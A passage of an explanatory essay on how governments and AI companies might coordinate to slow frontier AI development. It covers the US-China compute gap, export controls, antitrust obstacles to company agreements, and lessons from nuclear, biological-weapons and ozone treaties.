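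The Security Council can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. Governments would have to agree on less to adopt shared standards than to adopt a shared limit. Two countries could use the same test for dangerous hacking ability and still disagree about whether a model with that ability should exist.

Britain has proposed a compact through the G20, the group of major economies, whose leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Its members include the United States, China and the European Union, so a compact could cover most of the leading AI companies without waiting for nearly 200 countries to agree. But the G20 can't bind its members, and it works by consensus, so Trump could block a compact as easily as he could veto a resolution. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, isn't a member.

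### The gap in computing power

The United States has far more computing power for AI than China. In a 2025 sample of the world's AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found about 75% of the capacity in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) compared two of the largest sites and estimated that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. A training run that took a month at Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Huawei's site.

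Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without losing the American lead in AI, and he wants to keep the export controls that help preserve that lead. If the United States is six months ahead, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, it could use three months for safety work and still be ahead.

Bessent told CNBC after the Shenzhen summit that keeping the US lead over China was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips that week, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Goldstein says the lead may not last, because it rests mainly on computing power and China is determined to catch up.

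These readings are partly compatible, but any part of a six-month lead that the United States uses for safety work no longer serves as a margin against China. The lead may also be smaller than the gap in computing power suggests. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took little enough compute to train that a large Chinese company that knew the right methods could probably train equivalents. It would have more trouble running the thousands of experiments that produced those methods.

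The gap also affects which kind of limit each country would prefer. Suppose American models score 100 on some index of capability and Chinese models score 90. A common ceiling of 105 would let China catch up, while a common speed limit of five points a year would keep it ten points behind for as long as the limit lasted. The United States therefore has a reason to prefer a speed limit, and China has a reason to prefer a ceiling if it accepts any limit.

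Export controls make this conflict worse because they make the United States more confident that it can slow down safely, while giving China a reason to see the slowdown as a trap. To reach a deal, the United States might have to relax some of the controls in exchange for inspections. Amodei opposes relaxing them and wants the United States to hold "the line on export controls" while it negotiates.

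### Why companies can't simply agree

A legislature can end the race between companies in its country by binding them all to the same limit, but rival countries have no legislature above them. Without a law, the companies would have to agree on a limit among themselves. That agreement might be illegal, which is why Amodei says some forms of coordination will need government support.

The main obstacle to an agreement between companies in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output almost automatically. They judge most other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would have to wait for better products, and a court might well treat the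 delay as a restriction of output.

The agreement might be illegal even if its motive is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, and the argument for pacing is very close to that one.

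European law is similar. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The companies had only held back a technology, without fixing prices. That technology would have protected people's health, so AI companies could argue that their case was the opposite, but few lawyers would advise them to rely on that.

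Under American antitrust law, executives can go to prison for the worst violations, and customers can sue for three times their losses. Anthropic can safely decide on its own to delay a model, and rivals can usually share safety research or develop common tests. Offering to wait 90 days if OpenAI does the same is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has brought cases over mere invitations to collude.

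The simplest solution is for Congress to set the pace of AI development itself, because each company would then be obeying the law rather than a private agreement. Congress could also exempt agreements on pace from antitrust law, though this might let the leading companies protect themselves from newcomers. A quicker route might be the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and give the companies a defense against antitrust claims. The government used the act during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

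The White House accord wouldn't by itself shield AI companies from antitrust law if they agreed to slow down. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies couldn't excuse price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known about it and gone along.

### What earlier treaties suggest

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that states are unlikely to halt all frontier development, and that a ban has a chance only if it is precise and allows beneficial work to continue. Earlier agreements mostly support this view, though precision alone was not enough to make them succeed.

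In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The ban held because other countries could detect a violation, and because the three could go on testing underground. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and its more than 300 monitoring stations can detect small blasts on the other side of the world, but the United States and China have signed but not ratified it. A training run produces no seismic signal, so it would be much easier to hide. And a limit that covered only pretraining would probably lead companies to move their work into reinforcement learning, much as the 1963 treaty led countries to test underground.

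The United States and the Soviet Union went further in 1987, when they agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and they destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Inspectors had a simple job because even one such missile at a declared site would prove a violation. Both countries could give up these missiles because they kept others on ships and aircraft. The treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile and couldn't make it stop. According to Goldstein, Anthropic cites this treaty as an example of working verification but says that such systems took decades to build. AI would also be harder to define in a treaty, because better software can make the same chips far more productive, while a missile's range stays roughly the same after it leaves the factory.

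The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The United States had already given up its own program, partly because its military had better weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected this but learned the program's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Assuming a 2% chance per year that each member of a secret project will report it may therefore be far too optimistic for a police state.

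The ban on biological weapons is probably the closest precedent for AI, because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons, just as the same data center can serve customers or train a forbidden model. A limit on AI would be easier to verify in one respect, since frontier training needs large numbers of specialized chips that inspectors can count. But the temptation to cheat would be stronger, because advanced AI is worth far more to a government or a company than anthrax was.

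Chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that once cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays, are the best example of a civil technology that countries gave up together. They destroy the ozone layer, and under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 every country eventually agreed to phase them out. Manufacturers had substitutes to sell, rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Cheating could also be detected by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell.

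Advanced AI has no such complete substitute. Specialized systems could replace it for some purposes, such as finding drugs, but a country that gave up general systems would still lose military and economic power, which no country lost by changing refrigerants. The protocol's trade restrictions would be easier to copy. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, so countries that agreed on a limit could deny those machines to any country that refused to join.
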